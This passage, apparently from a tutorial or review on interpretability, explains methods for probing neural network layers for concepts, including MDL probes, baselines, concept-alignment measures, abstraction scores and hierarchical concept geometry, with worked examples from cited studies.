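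The earlier example of a non-linear encoding illustrates this. Plural subjects gave (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and singular ones gave (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These values carry 1 bit of ordinary information about whether the subject is plural. For logistic regression the usable information is 0, because no choice of weights has a lower average loss than answering 0.5 every time. Weights that classify three of the points correctly lose at least as much on the fourth as they gain on the others. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the usable information rises to 1 bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this is consistent with the rule that computation adds no information, since the extra step only makes existing information easier to use. By this measure, a layer can hold more of an abstraction than the input does, which is what people usually mean when they say a network has learned it.

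### Counting the effort in bits

Usable information depends on the choice of V, and it assumes enough data to find the best probe in V. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of finding the probe as well. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a good probe, n labels would cost

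−Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | hᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n.

If the probe gives a label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.1, it takes 3.3 bits. Bob does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe to him.

The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With K classes, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the length is

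L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1), summed over i = 1 to S−1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

Suppose we have 1,000 sentences with singular or plural subjects, in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. In layer A, a probe trained on those 100 sentences gives the right answers in the second block a probability of 0.9, so that block takes 61 bits. In layer B the probability is only 0.6, and the block takes 295 bits. After training on 500 sentences, both probes reach 0.95, and the third block takes 37 bits in either layer. The totals are 198 bits for layer A and 432 for layer B. A researcher who trained on 500 sentences and reported only the final accuracy would see no difference between the layers, even though the concept is much easier to learn from layer A.

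The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − (average over weights θ drawn from β) Σ log₂ p_θ(zᵢ | hᵢ).

Alice and Bob agree in advance on α, a distribution over the probe's weights, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures in bits how far β has moved from α, so a probe that needs many precisely set weights takes more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The online code was 96,000 bits long for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones, a far larger relative difference. The variational method, which also prunes units the probe does not need, kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

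On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong order. Code length gave the right order, with 173,000 bits for real tags and 302,000 for random ones. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, accuracy gave the wrong order for eight and code length for none. The online code only requires retraining the same kind of probe on growing portions of the data, so it adds little work to most studies.

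### Comparing with an untrained network and with the raw input

Even a low-effort probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. An untrained network passes much of its input on to later layers, so researchers use one as a baseline. Hewitt and Liang sent ELMo's word vectors through a context layer with random weights, and a linear probe on that layer's output identified the part of speech of 96.3% of words correctly. The same kind of probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so training made almost no difference to accuracy. The control-task gap differed much more, at 20.6 points for the untrained layer and 31.4 for the trained one. Individual words were harder to identify in the trained layer, so the probe there probably relied less on memorised words and more on something ELMo had learned. Hewitt takes this as a sign that the second layer encodes parts of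 speech.

Voita and Titov made the comparison for several properties. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. The table gives accuracy for the first layer and, in brackets, the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

| Property | Word vectors only | Random weights above | Trained ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% (462) | 95.7% (294) | 97.8% (192) |
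| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% (175) | 90.3% (106) | 94.0% (74) |
| Type of phrase | 75.9% (1,149) | 77.6% (1,081) | 86.4% (570) |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 81.1% (381) | 84.4% (365) | 91.9% (212) |

Random mixing of neighbouring words accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in accuracy from the word vectors to the trained layer for part of speech, but only about a sixth for phrase type. The phrase-type result is therefore much better evidence that training produced something, even though its accuracy is lower.

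A baseline on the raw input answers a related question: how much does the label depend on context at all? The probes for ambition, for example, did nearly as well on the starting vectors as at layer 15. Pimentel and colleagues express such differences in bits. They define the gain as

G = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)),

where c replaces each activation with a stored vector for the word alone. They tested a multilingual version of the language model BERT on eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. The stored vector leaves 0.39 bits and BERT's activation leaves 0.23, a gain of 0.16. In six of the languages BERT had no measurable advantage. Most words have one usual part of speech, so this property says little about what a network does with context. For grammatical relations BERT was better in all eleven languages, though by 12% of the total uncertainty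 at most. Belinkov reports that later work found this approach and control tasks to be nearly equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

Subtracting one score from another can hide a real contribution. Suppose the word vectors reveal the subject's number in half of all sentences and nothing in the rest, while the activations reveal it only in that other half. Each source provides 0.5 bits, and the difference is zero, although the activations supply exactly what the word vectors lack. *Conditional probing* (2021) therefore gives the baseline B to both probes and measures what the activation adds:

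I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h).

In this example the result is 0.5 bits. In practice, the researcher trains one probe on B joined to a vector of zeros and another on B joined to h, then compares their losses.

A probe may beat these baselines even if the network did not need the concept for its task. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the activations.

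### Finding out whether the probe reads a correlate

If most horses in a set of photographs stand on grass, a probe trained to detect horses can pass all the checks so far and still be detecting grass. The activations contain information about grass, the trained network may represent it better than an untrained one would, and the rule that grass means a horse is easy to learn.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far this happens in their ResNet50 probes. Each of the 148 kinds of object appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image. For every concept they also trained a deliberately wrong probe, as follows for horses:

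1. Train an ordinary horse probe.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 images labelled "horse" and 50 ordinary images without horses as negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which contain real horses.

The ordinary probes were 81% accurate on average. The second probes, which had never seen an example of their concept, were 74% accurate. To compare the directions v and w of the two probes, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the cosine similarity,

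cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The two probes are similar partly because of how the second was trained. Its positive examples were images that the first probe scored highly, which likely pulled its direction towards the first probe's. The probes may also share something other than scenery. The false positives for "dog" suggested that the probe relied on features of living animals in general, which dogs do have. Even so, accuracy is not a reliable measure of whether a probe has found the intended concept, since a probe can get about three quarters of the answers right without being trained on any examples of the concept.

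Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures of concept alignment, the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept and not its correlates. The first is the accuracy on replaced backgrounds mentioned earlier, which they call hard accuracy. If x̃ᵢ is test image i with a random background that does not contain the concept, yᵢ is its label and ŷ is the probe's answer, then

A = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ],

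where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. The layer's activation is a grid of U positions, so the probe's total score is a sum of contributions from each position u:

c(u) = v(u)·h(u) + b/U.

Let c⁺(u) be the contribution where it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let m(u) be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Over N images that contain the object,

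S = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σᵤ mᵢ(u) cᵢ⁺(u) / Σᵤ cᵢ⁺(u) ].

If four positions contribute 3, 1, −2 and 1, and the horse occupies only the first, the score for that image is 3/5, or 0.6.

Augmentation robustness tests whether the direction ignores changes that leave the concept intact. Let T be such a change, for instance flipping the image, and let Δhᵢ be the resulting difference in the activation. With v scaled to length 1,

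R = 1 − (1/N) Σ |v·Δhᵢ| / ‖Δhᵢ‖.

If v is (1, 0) and the change shifts the activation by (0.3, 0.4), the shift has length 0.5 and its component along v is 0.3. The fraction is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and R is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the shift is (0, 0.5), none of it lies along v, so R is 1. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues changed images by flipping them, removing colour, adding random noise and replacing the backgrounds.

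The main results below are averages over five repetitions. "Pooled" probes ignore where in the image a feature appears, and the last column shows robustness to new backgrounds.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy on replaced backgrounds | Segmentation score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (standard) | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
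| Trained on object masks | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Average of standard and mask-trained | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Trained on object masks, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

After correction for chance, the standard probe's accuracy falls from 66% to 10% when the backgrounds change. No method in the table exceeds 0.607 on the altered images. Pooling improves most of the figures, probably because a probe with fewer weights can fit fewer accidental patterns.

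Each measure needs careful interpretation. A horse pasted into a kitchen is an unusual image, and ResNet50 may process it badly, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from the network rather than the probe. The segmentation score depends on the object's size. If a car fills 16% of the picture, a probe that draws its evidence evenly from the whole picture will score 0.16. Robustness values look high because almost any two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.99, so 0.938 indicates considerable sensitivity to the background.

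Hard accuracy and augmentation robustness can also be used for text. In the cabinet example, a nearby noun of the wrong number plays the role of a misleading background. If the nearest noun agrees with the subject in 90% of the test sentences, a probe that reads only the nearest noun will be 90% accurate overall but wrong on all of the remaining 10%. Testing those sentences separately reveals the failure. For augmentation, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest spelling errors, changes in capitalisation and translation. They proposed these for training probes, and warn that a change used in training can no longer serve as a test. The segmentation score, however, needs images in which someone has outlined the object. One could add up contributions word by word instead, but in a transformer the activation at "cabinet" also contains information from "keys", so evidence found at a word may not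 come from that word.

### What low accuracy can mean

When a probe fails, the concept may be absent from the activations, the network may encode it in a form that the probe cannot read, or the probe may have had too few examples. Barez and colleagues list the conclusion that a property is not encoded, drawn from low accuracy, among the inappropriate uses of probing. An inequality that Pimentel and colleagues use explains why:

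I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − (the probe's average loss on new data, in bits).

A good probe proves that at least a certain amount of information is present, whereas a bad one leaves the true amount open.

Hewitt and Liang found signs of a format problem in ELMo. Their best probe without a hidden layer reached 91.0% accuracy on grammatical dependencies. A probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8%, even after they had restricted it to widen its control-task gap. They concluded that the simpler probe could not reach some of the information about sentence structure.

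Training a probe on too little data can make activations appear to contain less information than is theoretically possible. In Finnish, Pimentel and colleagues' probes left 0.25 bits of uncertainty about part of speech when given BERT's activations, and 0.19 bits when given only the stored word vectors. The activations contain at least as much information as the word alone, so the probes must have failed to learn how to extract it from the available examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found that their standard probes kept improving as they raised the number of training images per class from 10 to 250.

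Further experiments can narrow down why a probe's accuracy is low. If accuracy is still rising as examples are added, the probe needs more data. If a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails, and does much worse on random labels, the concept is probably present in a non-linear form. Belinkov also describes using a separate model, trained to predict the concept directly from the raw input, as an upper bound. If that model fails, the labels or the data are more likely to be the problem. If it succeeds while every probe fails despite ample data, the layer has probably lost the concept or encodes it in a form that none of those probes can read.

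## Measuring whether a concept keeps the same direction in every context

A probe can pass all the earlier checks even if the layer has unrelated markers for one concept, like the two markers for plural subjects in the first example. An image network might likewise mark red squares one way and blue squares another. In an abstract representation, changing a circle to a square should move the activation in the same direction whatever the colour.

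### The abstraction score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, define the abstraction score for two concepts with two values each, such as shape and colour:

1. Average the activations of each of the four classes, which gives the means μ(red square), μ(red circle), μ(blue square) and μ(blue circle).
2. Form the shape direction within each colour: u_red = μ(red square) − μ(red circle), and u_blue = μ(blue square) − μ(blue circle).
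3. Take the cosine similarity of the two directions: α = u_red·u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

Here are two invented networks whose activations consist of two numbers. They differ only in where they place blue squares.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (5, 9) | (5, 3) |
| Blue circle | (1, 6) | (1, 6) |
| u_red | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
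| u_blue | (4, 3) | (4, −3) |
| α | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0/25 = 0 |

In both networks the first number is above 2 for squares and below 2 for circles, so a probe trained on all four classes can be perfect in either. The score separates them because it compares the whole shift from circle to square. One half of the sum of u_red and u_blue is the part of the shift that both colours share, and one half of their difference is the part that depends on colour. If ν is the squared length of the colour-dependent part divided by that of the shared part, and u_red and u_blue are equally long, then

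α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

In network A the squared lengths are 0.5 and 24.5, so ν is 1/49 and α is 0.96. In network B both are 12.5, so ν is 1 and α is 0.

A score of 1 means that changing the shape always moves the activation in the same direction, though the distance may vary. Yang and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the strict form of linear representation in work on language models. A score of −1 means that the two directions are opposite, so the shift that turns a red circle into a red square would turn a blue square into a blue circle. The score for colour, calculated from the same four means, is 0.98 in network A and −0.29 in network B.

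### Training on red and testing on blue

The practical counterpart of the score is cross-context generalisation: train the shape probe on red items only, then test it on blue ones.

A difference-of-means probe trained on red items has the weights (3, 4). In network B it gives blue squares and blue circles the same score, 27, so it can't separate them. In network A it separates them clearly, with scores of 51 and 27. However, the threshold halfway between the red classes is 12.5, so the probe would label both blue classes as squares. The direction still separates the blue shapes, but the threshold fails because changing the colour also moves the activation along the shape direction. The remedy is to centre the blue activations on their own midpoint. If half of the blue items are squares, this midpoint is their overall average, which can be calculated without shape labels.

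With this correction, Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate. After centring, the two blue means lie at +½u_blue and −½u_blue. The red probe, scaled to length 1, gives them the scores +½α‖u_blue‖ and −½α‖u_blue‖. A mistake occurs when random variation carries an item's score across zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around each mean, then

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ),

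where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. Take a layer where ‖u_blue‖/2σ is 2. The error is then about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. At α = −0.5 it is 84%, worse than guessing. In a network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the measured error stayed close to the formula.

Successful transfer does not prove that the directions are nearly parallel. Under the formula, if ‖u_blue‖/2σ were 10 instead of 2, an α of only 0.3 would give an error of about 0.1%. A study should therefore report the score as well as the transfer accuracy.

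### Where the measure comes from

Neuroscientists call the score parallelism. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues developed it in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020) to study how two monkeys represented a rule that nothing on the screen revealed. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials the task switched without warning between two contexts, reversing the correct response to every image. Once the monkeys had encountered the reversal with one image, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred which context they were in.

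Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. One of these groupings separates the two contexts, but most of the others don't match any concept a person would name. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. For each grouping, they trained an ordinary decoder on all eight conditions. They also trained decoders on three conditions from each group and tested them on the remaining two.

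To compute parallelism for two groups of four conditions, they paired each condition in one group with one in the other, which gave four difference vectors. They then averaged the cosine between vectors over all six pairs of vectors. They repeated this for all 24 ways of matching the conditions and kept the highest average. Keeping the highest raises the score even for unstructured data, so they compared their score with scores from shuffled data.

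Nearly all 35 groupings could be decoded, but few generalised to new conditions. In a 900-millisecond window starting shortly after an image appeared, the ordinary decoder identified the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy on conditions left out of training was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90%, and accuracy on left-out conditions was about 80%. The two areas therefore organised the same information differently.

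Bernardi and colleagues also linked the organisation of neural activity to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell by 5 to 7 points, but this drop was much more uncertain and not statistically significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

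They found the same pattern in an artificial network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear decoder applied to the last hidden layer could read all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, including arbitrary ones such as 1, 2, 4 and 7 against the rest. The decoder generalised to left-out digits only for the two groupings in the training task, so decoding alone could not have identified which distinctions the network had learned.

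A lower score is not always a defect. If the four means form a perfect parallelogram, no linear readout can separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares. A task may need that separation, and the colour-dependent part of the shape direction makes it possible. Simulations by Bernardi and colleagues showed that moderate distortions of a regular arrangement can make every grouping readable while generalisation stays high.

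### A geometry for animals, mammals and dogs

Shape and colour can occur in any combination, but "dog" and "mammal" cannot, because every dog is a mammal. One of the four class means, the one for dogs that are not mammals, would therefore be missing. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose a different pattern for such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

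Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, which compares the final activation with a stored output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The larger the dot product, the more probable the token. Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors γ(y), which means centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ).

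Adding a vector ℓ to the correspondingly transformed activation changes the log-odds between tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A vector for "animal" should make animal words more probable without favouring "dog" over "eagle". For this to hold exactly, ℓ_animal must have the same dot product with every animal word. From this requirement Park and colleagues derive that a narrower concept equals the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement:

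- ℓ_animal is perpendicular to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal;
- ℓ_mammal is perpendicular to ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal;
- the two refinements, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal, are perpendicular to each other.

The vectors (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (2, 1, 1) for "dog" fit this pattern. If "bird" is (2, −1, 0), its cosine similarity with "mammal" is 0.6, because both contain the "animal" vector.

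Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words' projections onto that vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by −0.06. These shifts follow from dot products between stored vectors and are the same for every input text, so they do not test what the earlier layers compute.

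The cosine between a parent's vector and its child's refinement was close to 0, as predicted. When Park and colleagues substituted a random concept for the parent, the cosine moved far from 0, but this would happen with unrelated vectors anyway. For example, if the child's vector w and the substitute parent's vector p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between w − p and p is −0.71. In a more informative control, they assigned the output vectors to words at random. The cosines still stayed near 0, because every mammal word is also an animal word, and this overlap can produce the pattern even when the vectors are unrelated to the words' meanings. Park and colleagues therefore drew a separate 70% of the words for each concept, which breaks the overlap. The cosines then stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

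### Patterns that arise by default

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the perpendicular pattern is a by-product of whitening and high dimensions. Consider a vocabulary of six letters whose whitened vectors a to f are perpendicular and have length 1. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs", and a to be a kind of blegg called a "lant". With Park and colleagues' scaling, the vectors are

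ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a.

Both ℓ_blegg·ℓ_lant and ℓ_blegg·ℓ_blegg equal 1/3, so ℓ_blegg is perpendicular to ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg, although the categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues use the plain sum a + b + c, for which this relation fails until one divides by three.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors of n numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√n, here about 0.022, so most random pairs are nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on other material and got similar plots for "joy" and "sadness", for lists of unrelated objects, and for random, untrained output vectors. They would have expected the vectors for opposite emotions to point in opposite directions. With enough dimensions, simulations in *On the Origins of Linear Representations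 in Large Language Models* (2024) also produced nearly perpendicular concept vectors, whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

This criticism undermines the perpendicular angles as evidence, but it does not explain the result of the control with separate word samples. A cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the standard deviation expected from chance. When the vectors are shuffled, each sample's average mainly reflects the peculiarities of the words in that sample, so a second sample does not reproduce it. A second sample does reproduce the average when the vectors are real, which shows that animal words share something beyond the peculiarities of individual words.

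Their similarities may come from simple word statistics. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built vectors by assuming only that words occur near each other less often the further apart they are in WordNet. For a small hierarchy of organisms, their fitted curve falls by about 70% with each step. The resulting vectors showed the same nearly perpendicular refinements as Gemma's, but this pattern did not appear when parents were chosen at random. The pattern can therefore reflect real relations between concepts even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

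Park and colleagues' method covers only the output vectors and only concepts expressed by single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies hidden layers and includes names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". It fits a linear map from the narrower concept's activation in an earlier layer to the broader concept's activation in a later layer.

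### What can distort the abstraction score

High dimensionality is less of a problem for the abstraction score, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular rather than parallel. If 2,048 activations varied equally and independently, a score of 0.5 would be far above chance. But real activations often vary mostly along a few directions, which makes accidental agreement more likely, so the score must still be compared with scores from shuffled labels.

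The score needs crossed data, with examples of every combination of concept and context. If the data contain no blue squares, u_blue cannot be computed. The examples also have to be balanced within each context. If squares are larger than circles in both colours, a direction for size can produce a score near 1.

Too few examples usually push the score down. Random errors in the class means make u_red and u_blue look longer than they are, but on average they do not increase the dot product between them. With n examples per class, d numbers per activation, and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each number, two directions of the same true length ‖u‖ give

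measured α ≈ α ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + 2dσ²/n).

Suppose the true score is 1, ‖u‖ is 4, σ is 1 and d is 2,048. The measured score would be about 0.28 with 100 examples per class and about 0.98 with 10,000. One correction is to estimate each direction twice, from separate halves of the data, and use the dot product of the two estimates in place of the squared length. The score can also be biased upward if the red and blue sets contain the same pictures in different colours, because accidental differences between the squares and the circles then recur in both sets.

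A high score does not show that the network uses the concept, or even that it computed the concept. A transformer stores one vector for "key" and another for "keys", and it starts from these same vectors in every sentence. The difference between them is therefore identical in "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys that the guard lost" before the first layer, so α is exactly 1 before the network has computed anything.

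## Measuring agreement with a human hierarchy of concepts

The abstraction score follows one concept across contexts. A hierarchy such as WordNet is broader and records which concepts belong together. A network's uncertainty can be used to test whether it groups concepts as people do. If it does, it should confuse apples with other fruits more often than with motorcycles. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) built three measures on this idea in *Abstraction Alignment*. The measures assume that concepts a network often confuses are close together in its own organisation of concepts.

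### Adding probabilities up the hierarchy

The standard of comparison is an abstraction graph, a human hierarchy that links each concept to more general ones. For an image classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Match each of the network's possible answers, such as "oak" or "maple", to a concept in the graph.
2. Run the network on an image and give each of these concepts the probability that the network assigns to it.
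3. Give every more general concept the total probability of the answers below it. "Tree" receives the sum for all the species.
4. Compare how widely the probability is spread at different levels.

A concept may have more than one parent. If "tomato" is under both "fruit" and "vegetable", each should receive its probability, but their shared ancestor "plant" should receive it only once.

The spread at one level is its entropy, H = −Σ v ln v, where the v are the values of the concepts at that level. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Abstraction match is the drop in entropy from a lower level to a higher one, averaged over the set of inputs D:

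M = (1/|D|) Σᵢ [ H(lower level, input i) − H(higher level, input i) ].

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy at the level of classes is 0.95 nats, and the match depends on which classes share a parent:

| Classes that share a parent | Probabilities of the parents | Entropy of the parents | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| the 0.6 and one 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
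| the two 0.2s | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| none | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The match is the part of the uncertainty that lies within groups. In the first row, the network might assign all its probability to trees but divide it among several species. A classifier that always gives one class a probability of 1 has a match of 0, however its hidden layers are arranged, so the measure provides little information about confident answers.

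Even a meaningless grouping accounts for some of the uncertainty. If we divide 100 classes at random into 20 groups of five, the expected match for this prediction is 0.05 nats, or 5% of the class-level entropy. With two random groups of 50, it is 0.53 nats, or 56%. A high match for a coarse division, such as animals versus objects, is therefore weak evidence until we compare it with the match for random groups of the same sizes. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, used such a control when measuring the accuracy of image classifiers. They converted each predicted class to its broader WordNet category, then repeated this with randomly drawn categories of the same sizes.

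Boggust and colleagues' second measure, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the graph, a and b. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in a exceeds the highest value in b:

P(a, b) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ 1[ max over k in a of vᵢₖ > max over k in b of vᵢₖ ],

where vᵢₖ is the value of concept k for input i. It can test, for example, whether a language model prefers specific answers like "painter" to general ones like "artist". That comparison needs the probabilities from before step 3, because afterwards "artist" always has at least as much as "painter".

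Concept co-confusion, the third measure, finds pairs of concepts that tend to receive probability together:

C(k, m) = Σᵢ H(vᵢₖ, vᵢₘ) / Σᵢ H(0.5, 0.5).

For a single input, values of 0.4 and 0.6 give a score of 0.97, and values of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.47. But the two values need not add up to 1, so a pair can score above zero without any confusion between its members. For instance, values of 0.37 and 0 give 0.53. High-scoring pairs are therefore worth checking against individual predictions.

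### Images, occupations and diagnoses

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images only 32 pixels wide. The abstraction graph was the dataset's own division of its 100 classes into 20 groups of five. The network was 67.7% accurate. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty, compared with 5% for random groups of this size in the example above. Grouping classes as "trees" also removed a large share, but "medium mammals" and "non-insect invertebrates" removed little.

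A decision counted as aligned if the network was confident in one class, or in one group of classes once their probabilities were added together. Nearly half of all decisions were aligned, but these included only 18% of the mistakes. Given the network's accuracy, about one in eight aligned decisions was wrong, compared with about half of the others. In almost a quarter of all images, the probability was spread over at least four separate concepts, and these images accounted for half of the mistakes. Most mistakes were therefore not confusions between neighbouring classes. However, the 18% figure is low partly because aligned decisions include those where the network was confident in a single class, which are usually right whatever the hierarchy.

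Boggust and colleagues also tested five language models from 2018 and 2019, versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 that are far weaker than current models. The models completed sentences about people's occupations, birthplaces and the locations of places, with WordNet as the graph. On an existing benchmark that compares one specific answer with one general one, the larger BERT model ranked the specific location higher 42% of the time. The figure was 97% when Boggust and colleagues compared the specific answer and everything below it in WordNet with everything above it. In a test on occupations, the best correct answer at any level ranked above the best wrong one in at most 17% of cases. These figures depend on how many concepts are on each side, since the largest of many values tends to exceed the largest of a few, and wrong occupations far outnumber correct ones.

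In a third case, they applied the method to labels instead of a network's outputs. They compared the diagnosis and procedure codes in a set of hospital records with ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. Four medical coding specialists examined the results and were concerned that catch-all "unspecified" codes appeared so often, because a model trained on the records could learn to overuse them.

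### Scoring a hidden layer

These results describe outputs, which Boggust and colleagues use as a stand-in for a network's internal organisation. But outputs can fail to reflect that organisation. Halving the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities leaves its hidden layers unchanged, but it turns a prediction of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 and raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.06 nats. A middle layer may also place dogs near cats even if the output shows no confusion between them. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future methods could extract abstractions from the hidden layers directly.

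A probe can supply probabilities for any layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a network and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which uses such probes to look for personality traits in language models, writes the probe for layer ℓ as

p_ℓ(y | x) = softmax(W_ℓ h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ),

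where softmax converts one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities can take the place of the network's outputs in abstraction match. No published study appears to have tested this exact combination, so the following steps are a proposal and not an established method:

1. Freeze the network and train a softmax probe on one layer to predict the specific classes, without giving it the hierarchy.
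2. Run the probe on new inputs and add its probabilities up the abstraction graph.
3. Compute the match as a percentage of the class-level entropy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random groups of the same sizes, and compare.

In an invented example with four classes, the human hierarchy groups dogs with cats and trucks with buses, and the alternative groups dogs with trucks and cats with buses. The input is a picture of a dog.

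| Layer | Dog | Cat | Truck | Bus | Class entropy | Match, human groups | Match, alternative groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.66 (49%) |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.69 (68%) | 0.32 (32%) |
| Late | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 (42%) | 0.07 (42%) |

The early layer's score in nats is almost as high as the middle layer's, but only because its probe is so uncertain that any grouping accounts for much of the uncertainty. The human groups do better than the alternative grouping only in the middle layer. In the late layer, the little remaining uncertainty is spread evenly, so the score doesn't show how the activations are arranged.

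Such a score depends on both the layer and the probe. A probe's confidence grows with the size of its weights, so a fair comparison of layers would use validation data to rescale each probe's scores until its probabilities match the actual frequencies. Even if a layer represents dogs and cats similarly and trucks very differently, a probe trained to tell dogs from cats will exploit any small difference between them, so its confusions will understate how close the two classes are. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a related problem in ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, where probe accuracy levelled off and could no longer distinguish the later layers from one another.

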